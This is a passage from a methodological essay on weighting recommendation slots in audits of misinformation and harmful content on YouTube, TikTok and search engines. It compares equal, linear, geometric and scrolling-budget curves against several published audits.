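Weighting earlier videos more heavily is wrong, however, for measuring whether a trail gradually leads viewers towards misinformation. Suppose one trail has two videos that support misinformation followed by three neutral ones, and another has three neutral videos followed by two supporting ones. With equal weights, both score 0.4. Linear weights give the first 0.6 and the second 0.2, although the second is the one that drifts towards misinformation. Reporting the score at each step separately would show the drift.

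The auditor also has to decide where depth begins. Juneja and colleagues report that trails from seeds supporting election misinformation had positive scores, meaning that they leaned towards it. Their breakdown of individual steps points the other way:

| Seed and participants | Recommended videos supporting misinformation | Recommended videos opposing it |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting seed, Democrats | 1.8% | 8.5% |
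| Supporting seed, independents | 4.2% | 6.2% |
| Neutral seed, Democrats | 3.3% | 5.8% |
| Neutral seed, independents | 5.1% | 5.7% |

Linear weights can't make the first row positive, whatever the order of the videos. The most likely explanation is that the researchers counted the seed, which they had chosen themselves, as the first step in the score. A supporting seed followed only by neutral recommendations would then score about +0.3. Without the seed, the supporting trails contained less misinformation than the neutral ones, which weakens the claim that watching misinformation videos leads to more of them. The study's finding for opposing seeds still holds, because about a quarter of the videos recommended after them also opposed misinformation.

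Lahsaini, Lechiakh and Maurer (2024), in *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media*, used a measure further removed from what users see. They used six YouTube accounts with different viewing histories to watch recommended videos about abortion. For each account, they drew a graph in which an arrow from one video to another means that YouTube recommended the second beside the first. They gave the arrows geometric weights with p = 0.9, deliberately making the weights fall gently. With the typical eight abortion videos in a list, the first gets 18% of the weight and the last 8%. The researchers then combined six measures of a video's importance in the graph and labelled only the top 1% of videos.

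They also used position when scoring the labelled videos. They ranked the videos by importance and applied linear weights to the ranks, counting anti-abortion videos as +1 and pro-abortion videos as −1. The account with a feminist history had more pro-abortion and fewer anti-abortion videos than the account with an anti-feminist history. But its anti-abortion videos ranked higher, so it scored −0.35 against the other account's −0.42, which makes it look less pro-abortion.

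The first set of weights could plausibly represent the chance that someone picks a given recommendation next. The second set has no such meaning, because nobody reads down a list of the most influential videos. Linear weights also ignore how much more influential one video is than another. In a ranking of 68 videos, about the size of the feminist account's top 1%, the top video counts 68/67 as much as the next one, even if people would reach it ten times as often. PageRank, one of the six measures, estimates how often someone following the arrows at random would land on each video. Using those estimates as weights would give a share of visits, which readers can interpret.

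### Feeds that don't end

A social media feed is ordered, but it produces more posts for as long as the user keeps scrolling, so an audit can't collect the whole list. The posts near the bottom of the auditor's sample may be ones that few people would reach.

Jeunen models this with a scrolling budget. Each user arrives prepared to scroll a certain distance, and sees the post in slot r if the budget is at least r. If four users have budgets of 1, 3, 3 and 12, all four see the first post, three see the third, and one sees the fourth. The examination probability is thus the share of users whose budgets reach that slot. Jeunen assumes that budgets follow a Yule–Simon distribution, in which most are small and a few are very large. That gives

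v_1 = 1, and v_r = (r − 1) B(r − 1, ρ + 1) for r > 1,

where B is the beta function, a standard function in probability theory, and ρ is a parameter that the platform estimates from its data. The formula is simpler than it looks. Among people who have reached slot r, the fraction who go on to the next is r / (r + ρ). With ρ = 1, half of users go on from the first post to the second, two-thirds of those go on to the third, and 90% of those who reach the ninth go on to the tenth. The examination probability is then just 1/r.

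Under this model, as under the logarithmic curve, people become less likely to stop the further they get. Here the reason is that users with small budgets leave early, so those who remain mostly have large ones. On the ten-item lists used earlier, ρ = 1 gives List A 39.8% and List B 19.2%. The two lists tie at a ρ of about 0.36, where 74% of users go past the first post, and List B leads at lower values of ρ.

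Jeunen tested the model on a million sessions from a short-video platform in February 2023. The platform had randomly changed the rank of some posts. Each post filled most of a phone's screen, so the platform's logs recorded views directly. The table gives each model's prediction error (negative log-likelihood, where lower is better).

| Model of who sees each slot | Error, first 5 slots | Error, first 100 slots |
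|---|---|---|
| Standard logarithmic curve | 0.545 | 0.376 |
| Geometric curve, fitted to the data | 0.520 | 0.367 |
| Scrolling budget, fitted to the data | 0.516 | 0.350 |
| Observed average for each slot | 0.516 | 0.337 |
| Scrolling budget, adjusted for the user and time of day | 0.485 | 0.333 |

Over 100 slots, the scrolling budget closes about two-thirds of the gap between the standard logarithmic curve and the slot averages, which are about the best possible predictions from position alone. Over the first five slots, it does no better than a logarithmic curve with a fitted parameter. Knowing how far the user normally scrolls and what time it is improves predictions for those five slots much more. One curve for all users therefore hides a good deal of variation, and it is worth an auditor's time to calculate results for light and heavy scrollers separately.

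Outsiders can use Jeunen's formula but not the fitted version, because Jeunen doesn't report the estimated value of ρ. Jeunen also fitted the formula to a feed where users who tapped on a post stopped scrolling that feed and entered a second one of similar posts. The model doesn't cover the second feed, where someone who tapped on a conspiracy video would presumably find more.

The length of the sample matters more in this model than in the geometric one. With ρ = 1, an average user sees 2.9 of the first ten posts and 5.2 of the first hundred, so slots 11 to 100 account for 44% of all views in the sample. The total grows without limit as the sample gets longer, and collecting more posts does not bring an auditor closer to a share for the whole feed. Any reported share therefore has to state the depth it covers, such as "the first 50 posts".

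A platform can also choose later posts in a feed based on what the account did with earlier ones, so a sock puppet that lingers on partisan videos may find more of them as it scrolls. Weights that fall with position discount the later posts, which reflect the account's behaviour most. Such weights are right for estimating what a typical visitor sees in one session, but an audit of how the feed adapts should compare early posts with late ones and give both full weight.

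## The argument for counting every slot equally

Rows, grids and endless feeds make it hard to know which weighting curve is right, and one response is to count every slot equally. There are five main arguments for doing so, although some of them support a different measure.

### Judging the platform rather than its users

If an audit is supposed to judge a platform's choice of items, it seems wrong for the score to depend on how far users decide to read. Suppose an auditor collects List B, with category items in slots 4, 5 and 9, in January and again in June. The platform has changed nothing, but people have started reading further, and the geometric curve that best fits their behaviour has moved from p = 0.5 to p = 0.8. An auditor who updates the weights will report that the category's share has risen from 9.6% to 24.4%. People are seeing more of it, but the platform's recommendations are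 no worse than before.

The argument is strongest when a rule forbids the platform from recommending something at all. TikTok has published figures on election-related videos that it barred from its For You feed, as Howard, Neudert and colleagues (2023) note in *Evaluating recommender systems*, a report for the British communications regulator Ofcom. If a barred video appears in any slot of the feed, TikTok has broken its own rule, so an auditor checking compliance should give every breach the same weight.

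However, the platform also decides the order. According to Howard and colleagues, a recommender usually takes the available content, filters out what breaks the rules, selects candidates, ranks them by predicted interest, and then partly re-ranks them, for example to add variety. An equal-weight share reflects the ranking only insofar as the ranking determines which items make the list. In the American Airlines case, the problem lay entirely in the order.

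An auditor can examine order without assuming anything about users, by comparing the average slot of category items with the average slot of everything else. On List A, which has category items in slots 1 and 6, these averages are 3.5 and 6.0, so the platform placed the category higher than the rest. On List B they are 6.0 and 5.3, so it placed the category lower. Together, the equal-weight share and this comparison show how much of the list the platform gave to the category and where it placed those items.

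Counting every slot equally doesn't measure what people saw, and a regulator may care more about that. Howard and colleagues would ideally measure real-world outcomes such as terrorism or poor mental health, but these are difficult to trace to a recommender. Their next choice is the proportion of content users see that is illegal or harmful, because content has to be seen before it can do harm.

### Not knowing the curve

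An outside auditor who picks a weighting curve adds an assumption that is hard to test and gains some control over the result. Howard and colleagues compare the design of an evaluation to a "garden of forking paths", a phrase statisticians use for the many choices that can steer an analysis towards a finding, even when nobody intends it. They list nine such choices, including who does the evaluation and how to identify harmful content. Choosing a weighting curve adds a tenth, and there are many curves to choose from. Rampisela, for example, reviews several functions that discount lower ranks, including one proportional to 1/r.

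Even a choice between two weightings makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose two platforms are equally bad, and an auditor compares them under both equal weights and a geometric curve with p = 0.5, then reports whichever difference is statistically significant. For lists of ten with independent labels, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.55, so the second test can give a false alarm when the first does not. The chance of at least one false alarm rises from 5% to about 9%.

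The usual reply is that equal weights are a curve too, and ignorance about the curve doesn't favour them. Suppose an auditor knows only that attention doesn't rise down the list, and considers several curves possible. The average of those curves can't rise either, and it is flat only if every one of them is flat. Unless the auditor is certain that attention never falls, the best guess therefore gives more weight to the top. Someone who thought equal weights and p = 0.5 equally likely would average them and give slot 1 30% of the weight and slot 10 about 5%. (In a row of thumbnails, where attention can rise again at the edge, the average may have a different shape, but there is no reason to expect it to be flat.)

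The worry that an auditor could pick the curve that gives the result they want is more serious, but choosing the curve before collecting the data prevents this, whatever the curve. Platforms don't need a curve because they can count views. YouTube's violative view rate, for instance, is the percentage of views that go to videos that break its rules. YouTube estimates it by sampling videos, having people label them, and adding up their views.

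### Throwing away data

An auditor who pays people to watch and label ten videos, and then gives half the weight to the first, has wasted some of that money. It is possible to work out how much. If the labels are independent and each has variance σ², the variance of a weighted share is

σ² (w_1² + … + w_n²) / (w_1 + … + w_n)².

The variance of a plain average of m labels is σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of slots:

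m = (w_1 + … + w_n)² / (w_1² + … + w_n²).

The effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For linear weights on a list of ten, this is 55² / 385, or 7.9, so the weighted share is as noisy as a plain average of about eight items.

| Curve | Effective slots out of ten | Extra lists needed to match the precision of equal weights |
|---|---|---|
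| Equal weights | 10.0 | None |
| Logarithmic | 8.3 | 21% |
| Linear | 7.9 | 27% |
| Geometric, p = 0.8 | 7.3 | 38% |
| Prefix average | 5.9 | 71% |
| Geometric, p = 0.5 | 3.0 | 234% |

The gentler curves reduce precision only slightly, but the steepest reduces it a great deal, which matters most when the category is rare. Suppose 1% of recommendations are misinformation, and an auditor collects 100 lists of ten. Under equal weights, the 95% margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points. With p = 0.5 it is 1.1 points, which is more than the share itself. Half of the total weight rests on the 100 top slots, which contain one misinformation item on average and none in 37% of such audits. Each misinformation item there adds half a percentage point to the estimated share, whose true value is 1%.

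The greater precision of equal weights is of little use, however, if they estimate the wrong quantity. Suppose a category makes up 10% of items, the geometric curve with p = 0.8 correctly describes what people see, and equal weights miss the true share by two percentage points. More lists reduce the noise in both scores but not the two-point error, so from the ninth list onwards the weighted share is more accurate on average. With a one-point error, this takes 35 lists, and for a category at 1% with an error of 0.2 points, it takes 94. Many audits collect more lists than that, so the loss of data is a good argument against weighting only if the audit is small, or if the category is rare and the curve is steep.

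The table also overstates the loss if items on the same list resemble each other, as recommendations often do. If any two labels on a list have a correlation of c, and the weights sum to 1, the variance becomes

σ² [c + (1 − c)(w_1² + … + w_n²)].

With c = 0.3, the geometric curve with p = 0.8 needs only 7% more lists than equal weights, instead of 38%. The lower slots partly repeat information from the upper ones, so giving them less weight loses less information.

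### When one sighting is enough

Howard and colleagues point out that child sexual abuse material might have a very low violative view rate because few users circulate it, although even one piece on a platform should cause concern. If a single sighting of some material does the harm, it seems to follow that the slot it appears in shouldn't matter.

The conclusion depends on how people read. If they start at the top and stop somewhere, they see at least one category item exactly when they reach the first one. Anything in the category further down makes no difference. So if f is the slot of the first category item,

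chance of seeing at least one = v_f,

where v_f is the examination probability of that slot. With a geometric curve and p = 0.8, the chance is 100% on List A, where the first category item is at the top. On List B it is in slot 4, so the chance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. The equal-weight shares are 20% and 30%, which put the lists in the opposite order. An auditor who takes the single-sighting argument seriously thus ends up with another measure that depends on rank.

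Oak, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content*, use a version that needs no attention curve. Their Per-Pref-1 score is the slot of the first harmful item divided by the length of the list, so List A scores 0.1 and List B scores 0.4. Higher scores are better. The general version, Per-Pref-k, uses the slot of the k-th harmful item, which suits harms that occur only after several exposures.

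People who glance around a page don't necessarily see the highest-placed category item first. If they looked at each slot independently, with the same probabilities as before, the chance of seeing at least one category item on List B would be 76%, because they could still see one in slot 5 or 9 after missing the first.

Repeated visits partly restore the original argument. Someone who visits five times and gets a new list like List B each time has a 97% chance of seeing at least one category item, so the advantage over List A almost disappears. But that holds only when the category is common. If one list in a hundred contains it, the chance of seeing an item over five visits is 4.9% when the first one is at the top and about half that, 2.5%, when it is in slot 4.

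For the most serious material, auditors should report the number of items recommended instead of an average, however the slots are weighted. One illegal video in ten thousand recommendations is an equal-weight share of 0.01%, which could be mistaken for a good result.

### A score that platforms must answer for

Once a score has consequences, it has to be comparable across platforms and hard to manipulate. A series of audits shows how equal weights work under these conditions. Under the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation, the large platforms agreed to develop indicators of how much disinformation they carry. Meta, YouTube, TikTok and LinkedIn commissioned the company TrustLab to measure it.

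For the Code of Practice on Disinformation's *A Comparative Analysis of the Prevalence and Sources of Disinformation* (2023), analysts in Poland, Slovakia and Spain opened new accounts on six platforms, searched for keywords taken from current false claims and collected up to five posts per search. TrustLab calls the proportion of these posts that contained misinformation or disinformation "discoverability". It was 42.8% on Twitter, 31.3% on Facebook and 8.2% on YouTube. The Code's larger follow-up, *A Comparative Analysis of the Prevalence of Misinformation and Sources of Disinformation* (2024), covered 18,385 posts from five platforms in four countries. Facebook had the highest proportion at 44% and YouTube the lowest at 9%, and the platforms ranked in the same order in all three collection periods.

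TrustLab collected the top five posts, which in the terms used here is a cut-off at five. It chose that number based on statistical power calculations, its experience with earlier studies, and its limits of time and money. It didn't use any data on how far people read.

TrustLab then paid researchers at the University of Michigan to assess the measure, on terms that left them free to publish. In *Assessment of Discoverability Metrics for Harmful Content*, Resnick, Wu and Park (2023) judge it by whether it measures the right thing, whether repeated measurements agree, and whether platforms could manipulate it. The same tests apply to slot weights, though the researchers don't discuss them.

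Equal weights make scores easier to compare across platforms. If an auditor used a separate attention curve for each platform, a difference in scores could come from the lists or from the curves. Resnick and colleagues want the whole procedure to be simple to describe, so that it means the same thing wherever someone repeats it. "The share of the top five results that are harmful" meets that standard better than any attention curve.

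But most of their concerns about comparability apply however the slots are weighted. The choice of searches can greatly change the result, and new accounts may get different results from established ones. Labelling errors matter too. In their example, half of the items are harmful, and raters recognise 70% of those but wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones, so they report 40% instead of 50%. By comparison, switching from linear to logarithmic weights changes the score of List A or List B by less than three points.

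An auditor who counts every slot equally still has to consider rank. In 2024 TrustLab matched the posts from its four countries so that each sample had a similar mix of search ranks. If one country's posts had come mostly from the top of the results and another's from further down, rank could have explained a difference between the countries.

### Ways to game it

Resnick and colleagues compare the danger of platforms gaming an audit to Volkswagen's diesel engines, which the company programmed to control emissions only during tests. A platform could recognise accounts that only search, or learn which queries the auditors repeat, and clean up only those results. The researchers suggest adding new queries in each period. If the repeated queries return much less harmful content than the new ones, the platform may be cheating. A platform that can identify the auditor can game any weighting curve,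 so this kind of gaming isn't a reason to prefer one curve over another.

The curve matters if a platform gives everyone the same list but arranges it to suit the formula. Suppose it moves the category items in slots 4 and 5 of List B to slots 6 and 7:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Top five, counted equally | 40% | 0% |
| Geometric, p = 0.8 | 24.4% | 17.0% |
| All ten, counted equally | 30% | 30% |

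Reordering items within a long list does not change an equally weighted count. With a short list, such as the top five slots, equal weighting is the easiest measure to exploit, because moving an item from fifth to sixth removes it from the count. An auditor who wants protection from reordering has to collect well beyond the slots that most people see.

A platform may also be able to choose its auditor. Rezk and colleagues describe a market in which auditors have discretion over vague requirements and platforms have an incentive to hire those whose benchmarks suit them, which results in minimal compliance. A platform with lists like List B would prefer an auditor who used p = 0.5 and reported 9.6%, while one with lists like List A would prefer an auditor who used equal weights and reported 20%. A regulator could prevent this by prescribing one curve for all auditors. Equal weights are the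 obvious candidate because they are easy to verify, but a published geometric curve would prevent it just as well.

In later measurements in Europe, a consortium of fact-checkers and researchers weighted posts by their exposure, rather than equally or by a slot curve. According to Science Feedback's *What our first measurement says about disinformation on major platforms in Europe*, misinformation made up about 20% of exposure-weighted posts on public-interest topics on TikTok, 13% on Facebook and 8% on YouTube. The consortium repeated the exercise in October 2025, and Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports consistent findings. Weighting by exposure avoids guessing how many people look at each slot, but it is better suited to studying a whole platform than a recommender, because people also reach posts through searches,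 links and the accounts they follow.

### Is moving an item down a remedy or an evasion?

If a platform moves the two category items on List A to slots 9 and 10, the equal-weight share stays at 20%. The position-weighted share falls from 29.7% to 6.8% with p = 0.8, and from 51.6% to 0.3% with p = 0.5.

Whether the platform deserves credit for that depends on how people browse the recommendations. If p = 0.8 fits them, they now see much less of the category, and equal weights hide a real improvement. But if the auditor uses p = 0.5 for the same people, the curve is too steep, and the platform can report that the problem has almost vanished when the true figure is 6.8%.

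The question comes up often because downranking is a common policy. Platforms use it for what Howard and colleagues call borderline content, which is harmful but doesn't quite break the rules. Oak and colleagues prefer it to deletion because it preserves a range of viewpoints and freedom of expression. Deletion may also discard items that users want. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) found that removing or replacing unwanted recommendations reduced recall, the proportion of relevant items that a recommender includes.

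Oak and colleagues tested downranking on lists of 20 YouTube videos, of which 10% to 50% were harmful. They had a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compare the videos in pairs and moved the more harmful ones down. The table converts their Per-Pref-1 scores into the average slot of the first harmful video. (The model saw a few examples of harmful content first.)

| Harmful videos in the list | Original order | Sorted by OpenAI's moderation tool | Sorted by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Perfect order |
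|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.4 | 9.3 | 11.7 | 19 |
| 30% | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 15 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 11 |

An equal-weight audit would show no change in any row. The language model improved the slot of the first harmful video in every row, but it left the lists far from the best possible order. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, so newer ones would probably sort better.

The study's other new score, exponentially weighted normalisation, has the opposite flaw. It gives harmless items weights that halve with each slot, then rescales the total so that the worst possible order of the same items scores 0 and the best scores 1. List A scores 0.31 and List B 0.90. A list with one harmless video at the top and nine misinformation videos below it scores 1, because no other order of those videos would score higher. The equal-weight share of misinformation in that list is 90%.

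Oak and colleagues argue that this score allows fair comparisons between lists with different amounts of harm. Their own results suggest otherwise. Before any sorting, the average was 0.874 for lists with 10% harmful videos and 0.487 for lists with 50%, which is about what random order produces in each case. A low score can therefore mean a bad order or simply a lot of harmful videos. (They also report the harmless share of the first five videos, but those figures don't fit the definition. It should be about 50% in unsorted lists that are half harmful, and they give 74.8%.)

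### Downranking on YouTube

Reordering can also change what a platform recommends next, and an equal-weight share can reflect that change. In *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds* (2026), Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak tested two tools that change YouTube's recommendations on the user's own device. One moves videos further down the list the more likely they are to be harmful. The other replaces harmful videos with harmless ones drawn at random from a pool.

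The researchers used 18,000 sock puppets, 1,000 in each of 18 conditions. The conditions combined three treatments (downranking, replacement or neither), three viewing histories, and two places on YouTube (the homepage and the Up-Next list beside a video). Each puppet first watched 30 seconds each of about 100 videos, of which none, a quarter or half were harmful. Then, in each of 30 rounds, the software collected YouTube's recommendations, labelled them from their titles and descriptions, and applied the treatment. The puppet then picked a video from the changed list, with each slot a tenth less likely to be chosen than the one above it. In a list of ten, that gives the top video a 15% chance and the bottom one 6%.

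Li and colleagues measured harm as the equal-weight share of harmful videos in YouTube's list before the treatment. Moving a video down can therefore affect this share only in later rounds, by changing what the puppet watches and so what YouTube recommends.

| Harmful share of YouTube's own recommendations after 30 rounds | No treatment | Replacement | Downranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homepage | 8.48% | 8.13% | 7.00% |
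| Up-Next | 0.93% | 0.84% | 0.64% |

Downranking reduced the harmful share of the homepage by about 17%, and replacement reduced it by 4%. For puppets with no harmful videos in their history, the harmful share rose by 2.5 percentage points over the 30 rounds without treatment, but by only 0.8 points with downranking.

The result is surprising, because replacement removed every video labelled harmful from the list, while downranking kept them all on it. If Li and colleagues had scored the lists that the puppets chose from, equal weights would have given a harmful share of 0% for replacement and whatever share YouTube had supplied for downranking. Equal weighting therefore favours replacement on the changed lists and downranking on the lists YouTube supplied later.

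Li and colleagues suggest that the random substitutes made it harder for YouTube to infer the user's interests, whereas downranking left people with harmless videos that matched their interests. That is plausible, but they didn't test well-matched substitutes. The treatments also differed in strength. Downranking sorted the whole list by estimated harm, so it steered every choice towards the videos that looked safest. Replacement changed only the videos whose estimated harm was above a high threshold, roughly one in twelve on the homepage. The same software also sorted the lists and scored the outcome, so the puppets may partly have drifted away from wording that the software scores as harmful. Physical harm, such as dangerous stunts and self-harm, accounted for most of the overall reduction, and neither treatment had a significant effect on any single type of harm.

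The Up-Next figures also show why equal weights appeal to researchers studying rare content. With 3,000 puppets per treatment, the gap between 0.93% and 0.64% is about 3.6 standard errors. If each list had ten independent items and the researchers had used a geometric curve with p = 0.5, the same gap would have been about 2 standard errors, which is barely detectable.

These puppets changed their own lists, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about platforms that downrank, but it suggests a check. If downranking leads people to watch harmful content less, the recommender should start to offer them less of it, and the equal-weight share of their later lists should fall. If that share stays level while the rank-weighted share drops, the platform has only changed the order, and whether that counts as a remedy depends entirely on how rarely people reach the lower slots.

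## How far the choice has changed audit findings

Lists A and B were invented to disagree. In several studies that scored real lists in more than one way, the weighting usually changed the size of a figure but not the conclusion. The clearest exception is an audit whose main comparison reversed as the researchers counted further down the page.

### Sixteen algorithms, two scores

Hornig, Pera and Scholtes (2024), in *Misinformation in video recommendations*, trained 16 recommendation algorithms on data that Tomlein and colleagues' bots had collected from YouTube. Two were baselines, one recommending random videos and the other the most popular ones. Of the 15,070 videos, 1.3% promoted misinformation, 2.6% debunked it and 96% were neutral. The researchers scored each algorithm's recommendations with both the equal-weight stance average and SERP-MS.

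No algorithm had a positive score on either measure, and each algorithm's two scores were close. FunkSVD, which predicts what people will like from patterns in what they have watched, scored −0.1 with equal weights and −0.096 with SERP-MS. Three algorithms (SVD++, DMF and NNMF) scored slightly lower with SERP-MS than with equal weights, because their debunking videos tended to appear near the top. Two that rely on similar users or similar videos scored slightly higher with SERP-MS. All five did well on both measures.

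The order changed a little among the worst performers. Four algorithms, including random choice, scored above −0.05 on both measures, and Hornig and colleagues call these the worst performers. Two more, FFM and NeuMF, join that group under equal weights but not under SERP-MS. Someone choosing an algorithm to avoid misinformation would pick from the same five under either measure.

The linear formula given earlier shows how little position mattered here. Dividing it by the equal-weight share, m/n, gives

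linear share / equal-weight share = 2(n + 1 − r̄) / (n + 1),

where r̄ is the average slot of the category items. In a list of ten, the ratio is 1 when r̄ is 5.5, the middle of the list, and each slot higher adds about 18 percentage points to it. For FunkSVD the ratio is 0.96. If the lists had ten videos and only debunking ones affected the score, those videos sat at an average slot of about 5.7.

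Which videos an algorithm selected mattered far more than their order. The average stance of the whole dataset is about −0.013, so selection moved FunkSVD's score by nearly 0.09 and order moved it by 0.004. Labelling errors could easily be larger than 0.004, since a classifier with 83% accuracy supplied most of the labels. The researchers also trained these algorithms themselves, and YouTube's own system might order videos differently.

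### Breast-cancer searches on TikTok

Position made more difference in an audit of TikTok's search results, *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026). In May 2026, Jamie, Hosseinmardi and colleagues used 30 new accounts to search for information about breast cancer, collecting up to 25 results per search. Some accounts used clinical wording, some looked for other patients' stories, and some searched for alternative medicine, with queries such as "breast swelling herbal remedies". A language model labelled the videos from screenshots.

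For alternative-medicine searches about possible symptoms, 54.1% of the cancer-related results contained possible misinformation. Weighting the result in slot r by 1/r, the curve that Jeunen's scrolling model gives when ρ is 1, raised the share to 59.2%. The unweighted share was 63.8% in the first five slots and 48.9% in slots 11 to 25. Jamie and colleagues compare the overall weighted and unweighted shares to test whether misinformation clusters near the top, and conclude that it does only somewhat.

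Weighting raised the misinformation rate for alternative-medicine searches by five percentage points, which is noticeable, but the wording of the search mattered much more. Clinical searches about symptoms returned misinformation in 6.3% of cancer-related results, and the alternative-medicine rate was 8.6 times as high without weighting. If weighting had left the clinical rate unchanged, the ratio would have risen to 9.4, which would lead to the same conclusion.

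The weighting matters more for deciding how TikTok should respond. Jamie and colleagues argue that changing only the first few results might not reduce exposure much, because misinformation continues down the list. Suppose TikTok replaced every misleading video in the first five slots with a harmless one. If cancer-related results were spread evenly down the page, this would remove about a quarter of the exposure to misinformation under equal weights and about two-thirds under the 1/r curve. Their argument holds if exposure means what TikTok returned, but not if it means what people saw and attention falls as steeply as the curve assumes.

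### The first video on the YouTube homepage

An extreme change in weighting can make a much larger difference. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained 100,000 sock puppets by having each watch 100 videos from one of five political categories. They then measured how many homepage recommendations came from the same category. They did this for the first recommendation alone, which they presumed to be the most important, and for the first eight, which a visitor can usually see without scrolling.

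| Puppets trained on | First recommendation | First eight | Slots 2 to 8 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very left-wing videos | 58.0% | 33.6% | 30.1% |
| Very right-wing videos | 65.5% | 48.0% | 45.5% |

For the very left-wing puppets, the first recommendation was nearly twice as likely to match the puppet's politics as the others. An auditor who counted only the first slot would report that most recommendations matched, while one who counted all eight would report that a third did. The right-wing puppets got more matching videos at both cut-offs, leading by 7.5 points in the first slot and 14.4 points over all eight.

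Few people look only at the first thumbnail, so a less extreme curve is a fairer test. If slots 2 to 8 all had the same rate, the geometric curve with p = 0.8 would give about 37% for the left-wing puppets and 50% for the right-wing ones. These are only two or three points above the equal-weight figures, so the large gap in the table comes from ignoring seven of the eight videos.

### A comparison that reverses with depth

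*Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions*, the audit of COVID-19 searches on YouTube, compared three American cities with three South African ones over ten days in early 2023. For each city and day, the researchers averaged the linear score over 48 queries and four ways of sorting the results. That gave 30 scores per country, which they compared at five depths. The effect size, r, measures how consistently one country's scores were higher than the other's. The last column, calculated from the published test statistics, restates this as the share of all possible pairs in which the South African score was higher.

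| Results counted | Country with more misinformation | Effect size r | Pairs with a higher South African score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | South Africa | 0.49 | 79% |
| Top 20 | South Africa | 0.30 | 67% |
| Top 30 | No significant difference | – | About half |
| Top 40 | United States | 0.31 | 32% |
| Top 50 | United States | 0.36 | 28% |

All five rows use linear weights, so they don't test linear against equal weights. The finding changes with depth, because a deeper list adds results and makes the weights of the top slots more nearly equal. Equal weights over all 50 results would probably have shown an even clearer American excess, because they give the lower slots more influence.

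The researchers emphasise the top ten because of the first-page traffic figure mentioned earlier, which is a good reason if the question is which country's users probably saw more misinformation. The top-50 result is a better answer to which country's searches returned more of it. An audit that reported only one of these depths could have reached either conclusion, depending on the depth chosen.

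Downranking alone can't produce the reversal, which has been attributed to YouTube moving misinformation down the page in the United States instead of removing it. If both countries had received the same 50 videos, with the misleading ones lower on the American page, the linear score over all 50 would still have been lower for the United States. It was higher, so the American lists must have contained more misinformation overall, or fewer videos opposing it.

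The difference between the countries was also small. Averaged over the four sort orders, the published top-ten scores were about 0.01 higher for South Africa than for the United States, on a scale from −1 to +1. Replacing a neutral video with a misleading one in the middle of one list in ten would raise the average by the same amount. The gap was larger under YouTube's default sort order, where South Africa scored −0.21 and the United States −0.26, and every South African score was higher than every American one. The significance tests probably overstate the evidence, because they treat searches for the same queries on successive days as independent.

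### Four search engines with little trend by slot

In *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+*, Rönnback, Emmery and colleagues (2025) mostly found no effect of position. They sent neutral and hostile queries about LGBTIQ+ topics and people to Google, Bing, Yandex and Mojeek, a small British search engine, and collected the first ten results. Their analysis covers 561,317 results from Britain, France and Germany. NewsGuard, a commercial service, rated each website's credibility and political leaning.

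The main analysis counted all ten slots equally. The researchers then calculated the average rating in each slot separately, reasoning that poor sources would be less worrying at the bottom of the page than at the top. For queries about topics, they found no consistent trend in credibility or political leaning. For queries about individuals, they found slight trends in political leaning, but these varied by engine and country. Hostile queries, for example, showed a trend in all three countries on Bing but only in Germany on Mojeek.

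Weighting would therefore barely change the overall figures for topics. It could matter for a single search, though, because poor sources might be at the top for one query and at the bottom for another. An auditor reporting on individual queries would still have to check each one.

The choice of search engine mattered far more. The first page contained an average of 0.1 results from low-credibility sites on Bing and 2.9 on Mojeek. Linear weights couldn't reverse that comparison. Even if Bing always put such results first and Mojeek always put them last, their weighted share would be at most 1.8% on Bing and at least 10% on Mojeek.

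Rönnback and colleagues also note that an earlier study found political bias in search rankings only when it included results beyond the first ten. Together with the COVID-19 audit, this suggests that an audit of a short list can miss an effect of position that would show up in a longer one.

### Concentration and fairness

Weighting by position can change measures of inequality more than it changes shares. In *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm*, Hernandes and Corsi (2024) collected 143,976 results from Google's News tab in Brazil, Britain and the United States to see how far a few outlets dominate. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every outlet gets the same exposure and close to 1 when a few get nearly all of it. The coefficient was 0.822 when they counted every result equally and 0.919 when they used geometric weights. Some outlets also changed rank. In Britain, the Daily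 Mail ranked second by number of results and third by weighted results.

The curve they describe is much steeper than they intended. They wanted the first three results to hold 55% of the weight, in line with click figures for Google Search, so they solved p + p² + p³ = 0.55, which gives a p of about 0.37. But they weight slot r by p^(r−1), so on a long list the first three results hold 1 − p³ of the total, or 95%. A 55% share requires a p of about 0.77. If they used the published equation to calculate the weighted Gini, it describes readers who rarely get past the third result.

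Steep weights also raise the Gini coefficient by themselves. With p = 0.37, an outlet that appears once gets a weight of 1 in the top slot and less than 0.01 in the sixth. Half of the outlets appeared five times or fewer, so they would look very unequal even if Google had ordered every page at random. To find out how much of the rise reflects Google's ordering, Hernandes and Corsi would have to shuffle the results within each page and compare the recalculated coefficient with the original.

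Research on fairness to item makers includes some direct tests of different curves. In *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, Raj and Ekstrand (2020) applied several fairness measures to book recommendations and academic search systems. The measures often ranked the systems in different orders, and pairs of measures that agreed on one dataset often disagreed on another. The disagreement can't be attributed to position weights alone, because the measures also differ in how they treat relevance and what they count as fair. Raj and Ekstrand say they don't know which of these differences caused it.

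Raj and Ekstrand's later study of grids isolates the effect of the curve better, because they kept each measure the same and changed the model of how people browse. One measure, which compares a group's rank-weighted share with a target, is close to what a content auditor calculates. Its scores changed when the researchers assumed that people skip rows or lose interest more slowly, but the systems stayed in the same order. The order did change when they replaced a geometric curve with a model in which people may stop after finding something relevant.

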